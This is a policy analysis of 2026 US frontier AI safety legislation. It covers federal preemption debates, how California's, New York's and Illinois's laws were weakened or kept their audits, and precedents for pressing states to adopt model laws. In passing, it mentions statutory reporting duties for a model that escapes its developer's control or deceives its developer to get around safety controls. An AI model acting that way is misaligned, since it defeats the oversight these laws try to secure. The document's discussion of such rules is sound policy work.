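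*203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026), from Senator Mike Moore's office, reports 203 signatures on the June letter that Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, organised with Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican. The signatories included Alex Bores, Doug Fiefia of Utah, James Maroney of Connecticut, and Bill Cunningham, who had introduced the liability shield that OpenAI supported in Illinois. They made up fewer than 3% of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators, so the letter is better evidence of the opposition's range than of its size.

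Attorneys general have been less opposed to national AI statutes than their letters suggest. Phil Weiser of Colorado accepted that states could produce a confusing patchwork of laws if Congress did nothing. His objection in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress* was to a long, vague ban on state action without federal rules to replace it. A bill like the FRONTIER Act partly meets that objection.

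Most of the harms in these letters are ordinary, such as fraud, deepfakes, invasions of privacy and chatbots that encourage self-harm. Few state officials seem to be fighting for the right to regulate biological weapons risks. Keith reports that Fiefia, who wrote Utah's frontier safety bill, told a panel in December 2026 that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and that states should keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Fiefia also criticised the three-year freeze at the panel, although the July bill had already replaced it with a narrower, permanent one.

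A preemption clause limited to catastrophic risk should therefore provoke less state resistance than a general one. The FRONTIER Act was the first serious test of this, with mixed results.

### Objections from advocacy groups and unions

On 18 June more than 130 signatories, including trade unions, musicians' groups and child safety campaigners, asked Congress to reject the Great American AI Act. They mainly argued, in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), that nobody can separate a model's development from its use. If a state bans chatbots from helping users build a biological weapon, companies have to train their models to refuse, and training is part of development. A company could therefore challenge almost any rule about an AI system's behaviour as a rule about development.

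The groups cited a California bill on chatbots and children, whose critics had complained that it would force companies to change how they trained their models, although the bill was written to regulate deployment. The groups also feared that litigation costs might lead an attorney general with a small budget to drop a case against a rich company, even if the state would eventually win.

This argument was strong against the June draft but is much weaker against the July bill, which replaced the line between development and use with three listed subjects. Some groups changed their minds accordingly. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, criticised the June preemption clause. The group then supported the July bill, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Nat Purser, who works for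 an institute that promotes AI audits, also had concerns about the draft, but praised the bill's "narrower preemption" and its audit rules in another release on Capitol Releases.

Others objected to preemption in principle. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, opposed any preemption of state power over the development or use of AI, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Republican congressman Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

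ARI also objected to the July bill because it would still let developers decide whether to release a risky model, and the government could step in only afterwards or in an emergency. This objection matters more if a state gives up its own powers, because then neither the state nor the federal government could require approval before release.

### What differing state laws cost

The most prominent estimate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose chief economist, Trevor Wagener, calculated in November 2025 that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast. The estimate is therefore mostly a forecast of economic growth based on the association's own assumptions, and it hardly measures the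 cost of complying with state laws.

No independent body seems to have estimated what differing frontier safety laws cost developers. The cost is probably small so far, because only a few companies have to comply, the three state laws are similar, and a developer can write one framework that meets the strictest of them. Demand Progress and its allies have their own reasons for saying that states deliberately harmonised their laws and that the feared patchwork has not appeared, but they are right about frontier safety laws.

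Their case is weaker for AI law in general. Matt Schruers, who runs the industry association, told the December panel that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while other rules restrict the personal information they may collect to do it. He also said that inconsistent rules could be particularly costly for smaller businesses, and that some services might withdraw from states where complying became too difficult. This is a good argument for a national law on chatbots or age checks, but it doesn't apply to a rule that covers five companies with billions of dollars in revenue.

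### National rules or state experiments

The better arguments for a single frontier law are about expertise and who gets to decide. Federal agencies, unlike state agencies, can test a model using classified knowledge of weapons. Developers also tend to release one model for the whole country, so if California forbade a release, Texans would lose access to the model even though they can't vote in California. Congress is the natural place for a decision that affects the whole country.

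Supporters of the June draft relied more on competition with China. One of them, Republican congresswoman Erin Houchin, warned that fifty different laws would let China get ahead. But the FRONTIER Act would burden the largest developers more than any existing state law does, with yearly audits, continuous verification and emergency shutdowns. A sponsor who thinks American companies can bear those requirements can't easily argue that SB 53 would make them fall behind China.

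The states' best argument is that they have acted while Congress has not. California passed SB 53 in under nine months. Letitia James, New York's attorney general, said every state should be able to enforce its own AI rules to protect its residents. Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI", and the July bill would have bound the states for longer.

State laws also give Congress something to copy. Hendrix cites lawyers at DLA Piper who say the federal draft's rules for frontier developers appear to draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. But states can learn only some things by trying out laws. By 2029 the Illinois audits should show whether auditors can do the work and what it costs, but not whether audits prevent catastrophes, which are too rare for one state's record to prove anything.

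These arguments are compatible with a federal floor. The federal government could run the classified tests and issue emergency orders while states experimented with audits and disclosure. Alan Butler, EPIC's director, told the December panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. If a state law truly conflicted with a federal one, the federal law would prevail under the ordinary rule. The main weakness of a floor is that one strict state could still set the standard for the whole country.

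### The Senate draft and the change to a floor

In September 2026, any federal safety law still looked likely to override state laws. Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe releases, subject to a challenge in court, and override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, noted that the senators had not published any text and mainly disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar's involvement suggests that some Democrats would accept preemption if the federal duties were strong enough.

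Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Then Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would preempt only weaker state laws. It would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

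State opposition probably contributed to the revision, but the timing suggests the election mattered at least as much. The letters arrived in June, and the July bill still contained a ceiling. Once the Democrats won, Trahan no longer needed a Republican partner to get a bill through the House.

By early December there were two more proposals besides hers: the SAFE AI Act, from two Democrats and a Utah Republican, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that both would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None of the three proposals would override stricter state laws. Schiff's bill would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. CAIP had proposed something close to this in 2024 but found no sponsor.

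The new Congress meets in January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then will lapse. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so even a united party would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. With every member voting, that is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted in favor, the override could need 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

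AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has resisted anything that might slow the AI industry and that in September he signed a largely voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies. At a December panel, speakers from Utah's legislature, the industry and EPIC discussed the prospects for a comprehensive law, and none of the three was confident that one would pass within a year.

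With the change to a floor, the difficulty is therefore now in winning over the Republicans and the companies rather than the states. Schruers told the panel that he wanted a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". A federal law strong enough to satisfy most states might achieve that without a ceiling. But the companies would have to accept the stricter duties first and trust the states not to add more, and Obernolte has so far not agreed to that exchange.

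## Ways to make legislatures adopt a draft, and their limits

Congress can override state laws or pay states to pass a particular law. The expert bodies that write model statutes can do neither, so they depend on someone else, such as Congress, a court or a group of regulators, to impose consequences on states that refuse. The results have ranged from adoption in every state to laws that changed very little. The outcome depends mostly on what a state loses by refusing and what its government gives up by agreeing.

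### Child support and the threat to federal money

The Uniform Interstate Family Support Act covers child support when parents live in different states. Every state had passed an earlier uniform act, but the versions differed, and courts in two states could issue conflicting orders for the same child. The Uniform Law Commission (ULC) approved the new act in 1992. It lets only one state at a time decide what a parent owes and requires the others to enforce that decision.

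In 1996, Congress required every state to pass the Uniform Interstate Family Support Act by 1 January 1998 or lose federal funding for child support enforcement. Every US jurisdiction had enacted it by 1998, according to the drafters' commentary in the Maine Legislature's *An Act To Enact the Uniform Interstate Family Support Act Amendments*. The commentary, written a few years later, also says that states had between four and eight years of experience with the act. The first states must therefore have passed it about four years before the last ones, and before Congress made it a condition of funding. The final count doesn't show how many states passed the act because of the threat.

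A later episode in Idaho is better evidence. In 2008 the ULC amended the act to fit a treaty on collecting child support across national borders, and in 2014 Congress told states to pass the amendments by the end of their 2015 sessions. Some states were slow to act, and a representative introduced the Alabama Legislature's *HB354* (2015) only on 31 March. In April an Idaho House committee voted 9 to 8 to shelve Idaho's bill, after some members objected that the state might have to enforce the orders of foreign courts, including Islamic ones. Idaho stood to lose about $46 million a year in federal money, or roughly $28 per resident. The governor called a special session, and in May the legislature passed the bill. Idaho's legislators had already considered and rejected the draft, so in this case the threat of losing the money clearly changed the outcome.

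### Accreditation by insurance regulators

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members regulate insurers in each state, uses accreditation to press states to adopt its model laws, since it has no federal money to withhold. It set up the programme around 1990, after several large insurers failed and some members of Congress wanted federal regulators to take over. To be accredited, a state must have laws on insurers' finances substantially similar to the NAIC's core models, and its insurance department must pass a full review every five years.

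Accreditation matters because most insurers operate in many states. If an insurer's home state is accredited, other states accept that state's examination of the company's finances. Otherwise they can examine the company again, usually at its expense. Insurers therefore have a reason to ask their home state's legislature to pass the laws required for accreditation, which is unusual for an industry facing regulation. All fifty states are accredited.

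The accreditation programme does not give the association full control over legislatures. In 1993 the association suspended New York's accreditation because the legislature had not passed some of the required laws, but New York remained one of the country's main insurance markets. The requirement also covers only the core models on financial strength, so states can ignore the association's other model laws without risking accreditation.

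### The sex offender registration penalty

The Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act of 2006 sets federal standards for states to write into their own laws. It shows what a small penalty can achieve, although experts did not offer it to the states as a model statute. The standards specify which offenders must register, for how long, and how often they must report in person. A state that does not "substantially implement" them loses 10% of its Byrne grant, a federal grant for police, courts and prisons.

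No state or territory met the original deadline of July 2009, according to GAO's *Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act* (2013). After two extensions, 15 states had complied by 2011, according to the SMART Office, the Justice Department office that runs the scheme. It now counts 18. Brock and Nöel's *Sex Offender Registration and Notification Act* (2020) records that Pennsylvania lost its compliant status after amending its law in 2018, and that Delaware lost its own for a time.

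Under the SMART Office's *Byrne JAG Grant Reductions Under SORNA*, the 10% penalty applies only to the 60% of the grant that goes to the state government, so a state loses 6% of its whole allocation. NCSL's *SORNA Noncompliance Penalties* put Arizona's yearly loss at $599,700, or about 9 cents per resident, compared with $28 in Idaho.

Compliance cost much more than the penalty. Prison Legal News' *Some States Resist Implementing Adam Walsh Act Requirements* reports that states would have had to pay for new technology to record fingerprints, palm prints and DNA, and for staff time to handle more frequent reporting. The Justice Policy Institute, which campaigns for less imprisonment, estimated in 2008 that California would spend about $59 million in the first year to avoid losing roughly $2.2 million. It extrapolated from another state's figures, so the estimate is rough. But even if the true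 cost were a tenth of that, the avoided penalties would take nearly three years to cover it, not counting the yearly cost of running the new system.

A state could also get the money back if it sent the Justice Department a plan and timetable for compliance and spent the refund on carrying them out. Of the 39 states and other jurisdictions that faced the first penalty, all but Arizona, Arkansas, California, Nebraska and Texas asked for a refund. For those that asked, the penalty mostly became a grant for working toward compliance, and few have finished that work.

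States also had objections besides cost. GAO found that 27 jurisdictions reported conflicts with their own laws, such as over which offences should require registration. Many also said it was hard to generate the political will. Some states thought the federal standards would work less well than their own. Brock and Nöel warn that most research on the states' reasons is weak, but the penalty was so small that almost any objection would have outweighed it.

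The federal scheme had some influence even on jurisdictions that did not fully comply. By late 2012 the SMART Office had completed full reviews of 17 jurisdictions that fell short, and 15 of them had implemented at least half of the requirements.

Congress used the same percentage much more successfully to raise the drinking age. Under a 1984 law, states that let people under 21 buy alcohol eventually stood to lose 10% of their federal highway money. About half the states already had a minimum age of 21, and all did by 1988. Highway grants were far larger than Byrne grants, and raising the drinking age costs a state little beyond some lost alcohol tax.

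Federal officials can also be reluctant to enforce a penalty. NCJA's *Byrne JAG Penalty Bills* describes a 5% penalty under the Prison Rape Elimination Act that applied to nearly every state from 2014 to 2016 because they could not meet the conditions in time. Congress then suspended it for most of them. The Justice Department can also cut grants to states that fail to report deaths in custody, but has never done so.

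### India's court orders on police reform

India's constitution leaves policing to the states, so the central government can recommend a police law but not impose one. In 1981 a national commission's final report included a draft Police Act to replace the law of 1861, but neither the central government nor the states acted on it. In 1996 Prakash Singh, a retired police chief, asked the Supreme Court to order the government to write a new law based on the draft.

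In *Prakash Singh & Ors v. Union of India and Ors* (2006), the Supreme Court of India issued seven directions that would bind governments until they passed suitable laws of their own, but it did not order any legislature to pass the draft. Each state had to set up a commission to protect the police from improper political influence and a board of senior officers to handle transfers. Each state also had to choose its police chief from three senior officers shortlisted by a national recruitment body and keep that person in post for at least two years. Other directions protected field officers from sudden transfers, separated criminal investigation from crowd control and created independent bodies to hear complaints.

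Five weeks later, a government committee finished the Model Police Act of 2006, which addressed many of the same issues. The central government sent it to the states the next day, according to Jha in *The Gap Between Law & Practice Persists*.

At the hearing, no state government had asked the Court to reject the proposals. They resisted afterwards because the reforms would have taken a valuable power from ministers. Prakash explains in *States of Compliance* that a state government can send an officer who investigates a powerful politician to a distant post within days. The governments that had to carry out the reform were the ones using transfers this way, and no grant would easily have made up for losing that control.

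States also had an argument from principle. Shetty, in *Why SC ruling in 2006 on police reforms must be reconsidered*, wants them to challenge the judgment to restore democratic accountability and federalism. The concern is reasonable, because a police force that answers to nobody is dangerous too. But the directions left elected politicians considerable power. The chief minister or home minister would have chaired the new commission, and the state government would still have picked the police chief from the shortlist. The argument also cannot explain why eight states put serving police officers on the local bodies that investigate police misconduct.

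The directions applied only until states passed their own laws, so states could avoid them by passing one. A dozen states soon had new or amended police acts, and Jha puts the eventual number at more than 20. Several of these laws kept the structure of the reforms but removed the powers. Commissions could only advise, and governments could cut short an officer's fixed term for reasons as vague as "administrative exigency".

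Prakash, drawing on studies by the Commonwealth Human Rights Initiative, reports that 27 of 28 states set up the commission, but only Karnataka made the commission's recommendations binding. Only Arunachal Pradesh and Nagaland fully complied with the direction on police chiefs. No state complied with all the directions.

In 2018, the Supreme Court of India suspended any state law that conflicted with the required procedure for choosing a police chief, after the Attorney General told the judges that only five of 29 states had followed that procedure (*Prakash Singh and Others v. Union of India*). Some states then relied on "acting" chiefs, who had no fixed term. Telangana had gone without a regular chief since 2017, according to The Telegraph's *Supreme Court flags delay by states in appointing DGPs*. In December 2025, Jharkhand appointed a chief who had one day left before retirement, according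 to Hindustan Times' *SC seeks details of state laws violating DGP selection rules*. The Court tightened the selection rules again on 1 December 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Supreme Court Tightens Norms for Appointment of State Police Chiefs* (2026).

The orders may still have done some good. In Hindustan Times' *In DGP appointments, a sorry tale of police reforms*, two researchers compared police chiefs' terms in nine states. The share lasting at least two years rose from 18% (28 of 154) in 1986–2005 to 35% (42 of 121) in 2006–2026. The researchers call the improvement marginal, but the share nearly doubled. Some of the change may have come from more stable state governments. In Maharashtra, the average term fell from about 17 months to 10.

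### How much of the adoption came from pressure

| Law or standard | Cost of refusing | Before the pressure | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family support act | Federal child support money | Some states had passed it | Every state by 1998 |
| Drinking age of 21 | 10% of federal highway money | About half the states had it | Every state by 1988 |
| Core insurance laws | Loss of accreditation | States' laws varied | All fifty states accredited |
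| Sex offender registration | 10% of one grant, refundable | No state met the standards in 2009 | 18 states |
| Indian police reform | Supreme Court orders | States had ignored the 1981 draft | More than 20 new or amended police acts; no state fully compliant |

Congress imposes a large penalty only if a majority of its members support the law in question, and by then many states usually support it too. The apparent success of strong pressure in the first three rows therefore doesn't mean that the same penalty would work for a draft that few legislators want. Idaho's case suggests that money can win over a reluctant legislature, but Idaho was one of the last holdouts against a law that other states already accepted.

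In India, the Court pressed state governments to adopt a reform they plainly did not want, and it mostly got diluted versions. An American legislature under similar pressure to pass an AI safety law could pass one that requires publishing a safety framework but does not specify what the framework must contain. Whoever applies the pressure therefore has to check what each law requires, as the SMART Office and the insurance commissioners do.

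### Limits on federal pressure in the United States

Congress may not order a state legislature to pass a law. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a federal rule that made states either regulate radioactive waste as Congress instructed or take ownership of it. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, it held that Congress also may not forbid states to pass laws. Congress can still regulate companies directly and override state laws that conflict with its rules. If Congress banned state AI laws without setting any rules for developers, the ban would be more open to challenge, though its defenders could argue that it gives companies a right to operate free of such laws.

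Congress may attach conditions to grants to states, but the conditions must be clear, related to the purpose of the grant, and not coercive. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a funding penalty for states with a drinking age below 21, which put at risk less than half of 1% of South Dakota's budget at the time. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), it rejected a threat to take away all of a state's funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, which made up more than 10% of an average state's budget. The Court has not said where between those two figures coercion begins.

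A federal appeals court upheld the 1996 child support conditions in 2000, although Kansas stood to lose more than $100 million a year. The later Medicaid case made that decision less secure. Executive Order 14365 uses broadband money to discourage state AI laws, but a president generally can't add conditions that Congress did not authorise.

### Grant conditions for AI safety laws

Conditional funding could easily cover a state's direct costs. Utah's legislative staff expected HB 286, the state's failed AI safety bill, to cost $105,000 a year. Arizona's penalty over its sex offender register was almost six times that. A penalty of that size was far too small to pay for new registers, but it could pay for a small office that reads safety frameworks. But conditional funding would do little to persuade a governor who fears losing an AI company and the taxes it pays.

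Congress would also need to use funding related to AI safety. Cybersecurity grants to states would have a fairly clear link, but highway grants would not.

If Congress had enough votes to use grant conditions to make states pass an AI safety law, it would probably have enough to regulate the developers directly. Congress worked through the states on child support because state courts and agencies handle those cases. But the largest AI developers are few and sell nationwide, so one federal agency could supervise them. Grant conditions make more sense for things states would have to do anyway, such as setting the liability rules their own courts apply.

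### The insurance regulators' AI bulletin

The closest example of a widely adopted AI text is the model bulletin on insurers' use of AI that the NAIC approved on 4 December 2023. By 1 May 2026, 24 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted it (NAIC 2026). Four other states (California, Colorado, New York and Texas) had their own rules or guidance.

States that adopted the NAIC model bulletin made few or no material changes to it (Quarles, *Nearly Half of States Have Now Adopted NAIC Model Bulletin*, 2025). The bulletin calls for insurers to keep a written programme for their AI systems, covering matters such as internal controls, notice to consumers and the use of outside vendors. It deals with harm to insurance customers, not catastrophic risk.

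The bulletin spread quickly because insurance commissioners already had power over insurers and could issue it without a vote by the legislature. Of the 25 jurisdictions that adopted it, 21 did so in 2024 and four in 2025. None followed in the first four months of 2026, so adoption may have levelled off at about half the states. Three of the four most populous states have their own rules, which fits the tendency of well-staffed governments to write their own texts.

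The same feature makes the bulletin weak. It mainly reminds insurers that existing insurance law applies to decisions they make with AI, and it is neither a model law nor a regulation, as McDermott Will & Emery point out. Holland & Knight (2025) saw no sign of significant enforcement in the adopting states by May 2025. An insurer might still follow the bulletin to avoid trouble at its next examination, but it would have more reason to follow a statute that set fines.

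No state has a commissioner for frontier AI with similar powers. Attorneys general come closest, because they enforce laws against deceptive business practices. They could issue a joint bulletin warning developers that publishing a safety framework and then ignoring it may deceive the public. The bulletin would help most in states without an AI safety law, but it could not make a company publish a framework or hire an auditor.

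### Procurement, insurance and shared audits

A state can also set conditions on the AI systems it buys. A governor could usually order agencies, without a new statute, to buy only from developers that publish a safety framework and accept an outside audit. The preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act, the House safety bill of July 2026, would have left states in control of their own purchases, so states might keep this option even if federal law preempted stricter state safety rules. The ULC's study of how state governments use AI already covers procurement, so an established drafting body is most likely to take up the idea there.

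State agencies, however, are minor customers for the largest developers, so a company could refuse the terms of a purchasing rule and give up the sales. Several large states acting together, or the federal government, would have more influence. A purchasing rule also works less well for models a company keeps for its own use, and the next governor could cancel it.

Insurance could encourage safety if insurers refused to cover developers who lacked good precautions. But insurers may exclude catastrophic AI risks altogether, and a rich developer can go without cover. Making insurance compulsory would take a statute, which could be blocked at the same veto points as other bills. In 1957, private insurers would cover only part of the cost of a severe nuclear accident, so Congress combined insurance requirements with a limit on the nuclear industry's total liability. An AI law built on that model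 would limit developers' liability as well as require them to carry insurance.

Accreditation may suit AI safety better, because it could give developers a reason to support state laws. States that require audits could agree to accept an audit from any other state whose law met a common standard. A developer would then need only one audit, so it would want each new state law to meet the standard. So far only Illinois has an audit requirement, and it does not take effect until 2028, so developers have no duplicate audits to avoid. Accreditation becomes useful only after a few more states have passed audit laws without it.

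States could make such an agreement binding through an interstate compact. As APHSA explains, a compact overrides conflicting action by a member state and becomes federal law if Congress consents. A state that joined could no longer weaken its audit rule on its own, but its legislature would first have to vote to join.

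## What was removed before AI safety laws passed

California, New York and Illinois passed their AI safety laws without pressure from a grant condition or court order. All three laws make the largest developers publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but none forbids releasing a dangerous model. California's SB 1047 contained such a ban, as did the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated the ban out of the RAISE Act after the legislature had passed it. Legislators removed compulsory audits from both California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act before either bill reached a governor.

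### Five texts compared

The table compares SB 1047 with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) and *S. 8828*, which replaced that act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | SB 315, Illinois |
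|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Incident reporting | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, including contractors | Yes, for safety staff | No | No | Yes, for safety staff |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Ban on unsafe release | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Outside audits | Yearly | No | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
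| New agency | Board of Frontier Models | None | None | Office in the Department of Financial Services | None |
| Who may sue | Attorney General, for the safety duties | Attorney General; employees over retaliation | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost; 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation | $10 million; $30 million for later violations | $1 million; $3 million for later violations | $1 million; $3 million for later violations |
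| Effective date | Never | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

Every law kept the safety framework, but in a less demanding form. The RAISE Act as passed required a developer to describe protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk of critical harm, so the Attorney General could have argued in court that a company's protections fell short. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors. A company complies if it covers all ten and does what it wrote, even if its precautions are modest.

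A company can also rewrite its framework. All three laws give it 30 days to publish a material change, along with a justification. It could therefore drop a test it had promised to run, release a model the next day, and announce the change four weeks later. It could fairly argue that it had followed the framework in force at the time. Critics would eventually notice, and some companies would care.

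Shutdown rules have disappeared. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found none in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time.

SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. That law may not help much, since releasing a dangerous model does not in itself violate SB 53. An earlier version of a New York State Senate bill would have protected all of a developer's employees, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks.

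The later texts also broadened some provisions and added others. SB 53 counts an event as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, while the original RAISE Act set the threshold at 100. SB 53 also added the risk that a model escapes its developer's control, and New York and Illinois copied both changes. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

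That last duty partly replaced a stronger one. The original RAISE Act defined "deploy" to include a company's own use of a model, except for purposes such as developing and evaluating models. Its ban on deploying dangerous models could therefore have stopped a company from using one in its own business. Under the amended act, the company only has to tell the state about the risk.

### Incidents that no longer need reporting

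Suppose a thief copies the weights of a model that can help people make biological weapons, but nobody has been hurt yet. The original RAISE Act would have required the developer to tell the state within 72 hours if the theft was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under all three current laws, the theft is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury.

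The San Francisco Public Press (2026) reports that California legislators added this condition in the weeks before they passed SB 53, and that New York then copied it. State senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act with Alex Bores, had written his clause on stolen weights to avoid what he saw as a flaw in California's. He accepted California's approach in the December negotiations because Hochul's office insisted on it.

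The newspaper says the result was a change from an early warning system to paperwork after a disaster. This is mostly right, though the laws still require a report, even if no one is injured, when a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The summaries of internal risks might also give officials some warning. But theft is one of the easiest dangers to recognise early, and a state that learns of a theft only after an attack can no longer help prevent that attack.

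The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois is therefore a smaller improvement on California's 15 days than it seems, because companies have to report faster but about fewer incidents than the original RAISE Act covered.

Lobbying is the most likely explanation for the change in California, but nobody has published a document that connects a particular company to a particular cut. Technology lobbyists had told Senator Wiener that they disliked early versions of SB 53, and Anthropic, which eventually endorsed the bill, spent $200,000 lobbying on it. Wiener did not respond to the newspaper's request for records of his contacts with companies, and legislative officials declined to release them.

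### How Hochul rewrote the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, but the governor did not receive it until December (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). Legislators there traditionally hold a bill until the governor asks for it (MultiState, *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*). The governor can then negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature agrees to pass as a second bill after the governor signs the first.

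The delay mattered because Newsom signed SB 53 in September, before Hochul opened negotiations. This gave her a weaker law from another large Democratic state to offer as a replacement. Bloomberg Government saw her draft and reported that it closely followed SB 53 and removed the main provisions the industry opposed (*NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech*, 2025).

City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul then treated her draft as a best offer, and the two sides seemed stuck. Legislators later won back the 72-hour deadline, which starts when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. They also made developers describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, where California's law uses only the word "approach", but they could not save the ban on unsafe releases.

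The amendments also changed the test for which companies the act covers. The original act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. The amended act puts its main duties on companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so well-funded laboratories with little revenue are exempt from most of it. The Great American AI Act has the same gap.

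New York's new office is a gain because it can make rules to carry out the act and can consider further reporting and publication requirements. Officials could therefore ask for more information without another vote in the legislature. They probably could not lower the computing threshold, which is part of the statute. Developers will pay for the office through a shared fee, so a governor has little budgetary reason to object to it.

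Hochul signed the act on 19 December. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the original imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The criticism was fair, because the original did not define "unreasonable risk" or "appropriate safeguards", and a developer might not have known in advance whether a release was legal. But Hochul could have asked for tests or numerical limits to make the duties more specific. Her version instead dropped the unreasonable-risk standard and left the content of the framework just as unspecified.

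The original act seemed to have more public support than opposition. The San Francisco Public Press counted 79 letters to legislators, 73 of them in favour, and cites polling in which 84% of New Yorkers supported the act. Opponents spent more than $100,000 on digital advertisements in the weeks before Hochul's deadline. Hochul raised campaign money from both sides, so the money alone doesn't explain her choice. Bores co-hosted an October event for her that brought in nearly $250,000, and a backer of Leading the Future, the political network that opposed the act, later helped her raise funds in San Francisco.

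After Hochul signed the act, the legislature could in theory have broken the agreement by refusing to pass the amendments, and the stricter original would have remained law. Legislators kept their word, probably because a sponsor who breaks such a deal would struggle to get another bill signed. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, but Hochul did not sign the amendments until 27 March, so on paper New York seems to have banned unreasonably dangerous releases for eight days.

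Legislators removed the audit requirement and the whistleblower clause that were in the earlier print of the bill before passing it in June, so Hochul gets too much of the blame for their removal. Legislators also dropped a clause that would have stopped developers from using contracts to shift their liability to customers, and another that would have let courts look past company structures designed to avoid liability.

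### Why Illinois kept its audits

The audit clause that Illinois passed closely resembles the one that New York's legislators had dropped. Both clauses require a large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance". Under both, the auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and whether its senior safety staff have enough authority.

Illinois added safeguards to the audit requirement. The developer and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. To protect trade secrets, a developer may make auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

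Illinois's stricter AI safety law passed more easily than California's SB 53, which contained no audits by its final Senate vote. *Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements* (2026) gives the Illinois Senate vote as 52 to 5, and the House vote was unanimous. The final California Senate vote was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

A late starting date cannot explain why audits stayed in the Illinois bill but not in SB 53. The Illinois audits were delayed until 2028, but the audits removed from SB 53 would not have started until 2030. The wording doesn't explain the difference either, although the confidentiality rules may have reassured some companies.

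Support from OpenAI and Anthropic is a better explanation. Both companies backed the Illinois bill with its audits included, while no leading developer had endorsed compulsory audits in SB 53 or the RAISE Act strongly enough to keep them there. In 2025 an audit would also have come on top of an entirely new set of duties, but by 2026 it was the main new cost.

The bill's timing probably helped too. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model because the model could find security flaws, and CSIS writes that this greatly increased the Trump administration's concern about frontier AI. The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 the next month. Senators also had little time to change their minds. SB 315 had started in 2025 as a technical bill about predatory loans, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*.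 The Senate replaced the whole text by amendment and passed it on 21 May, and the General Assembly finished work on it eight days later.

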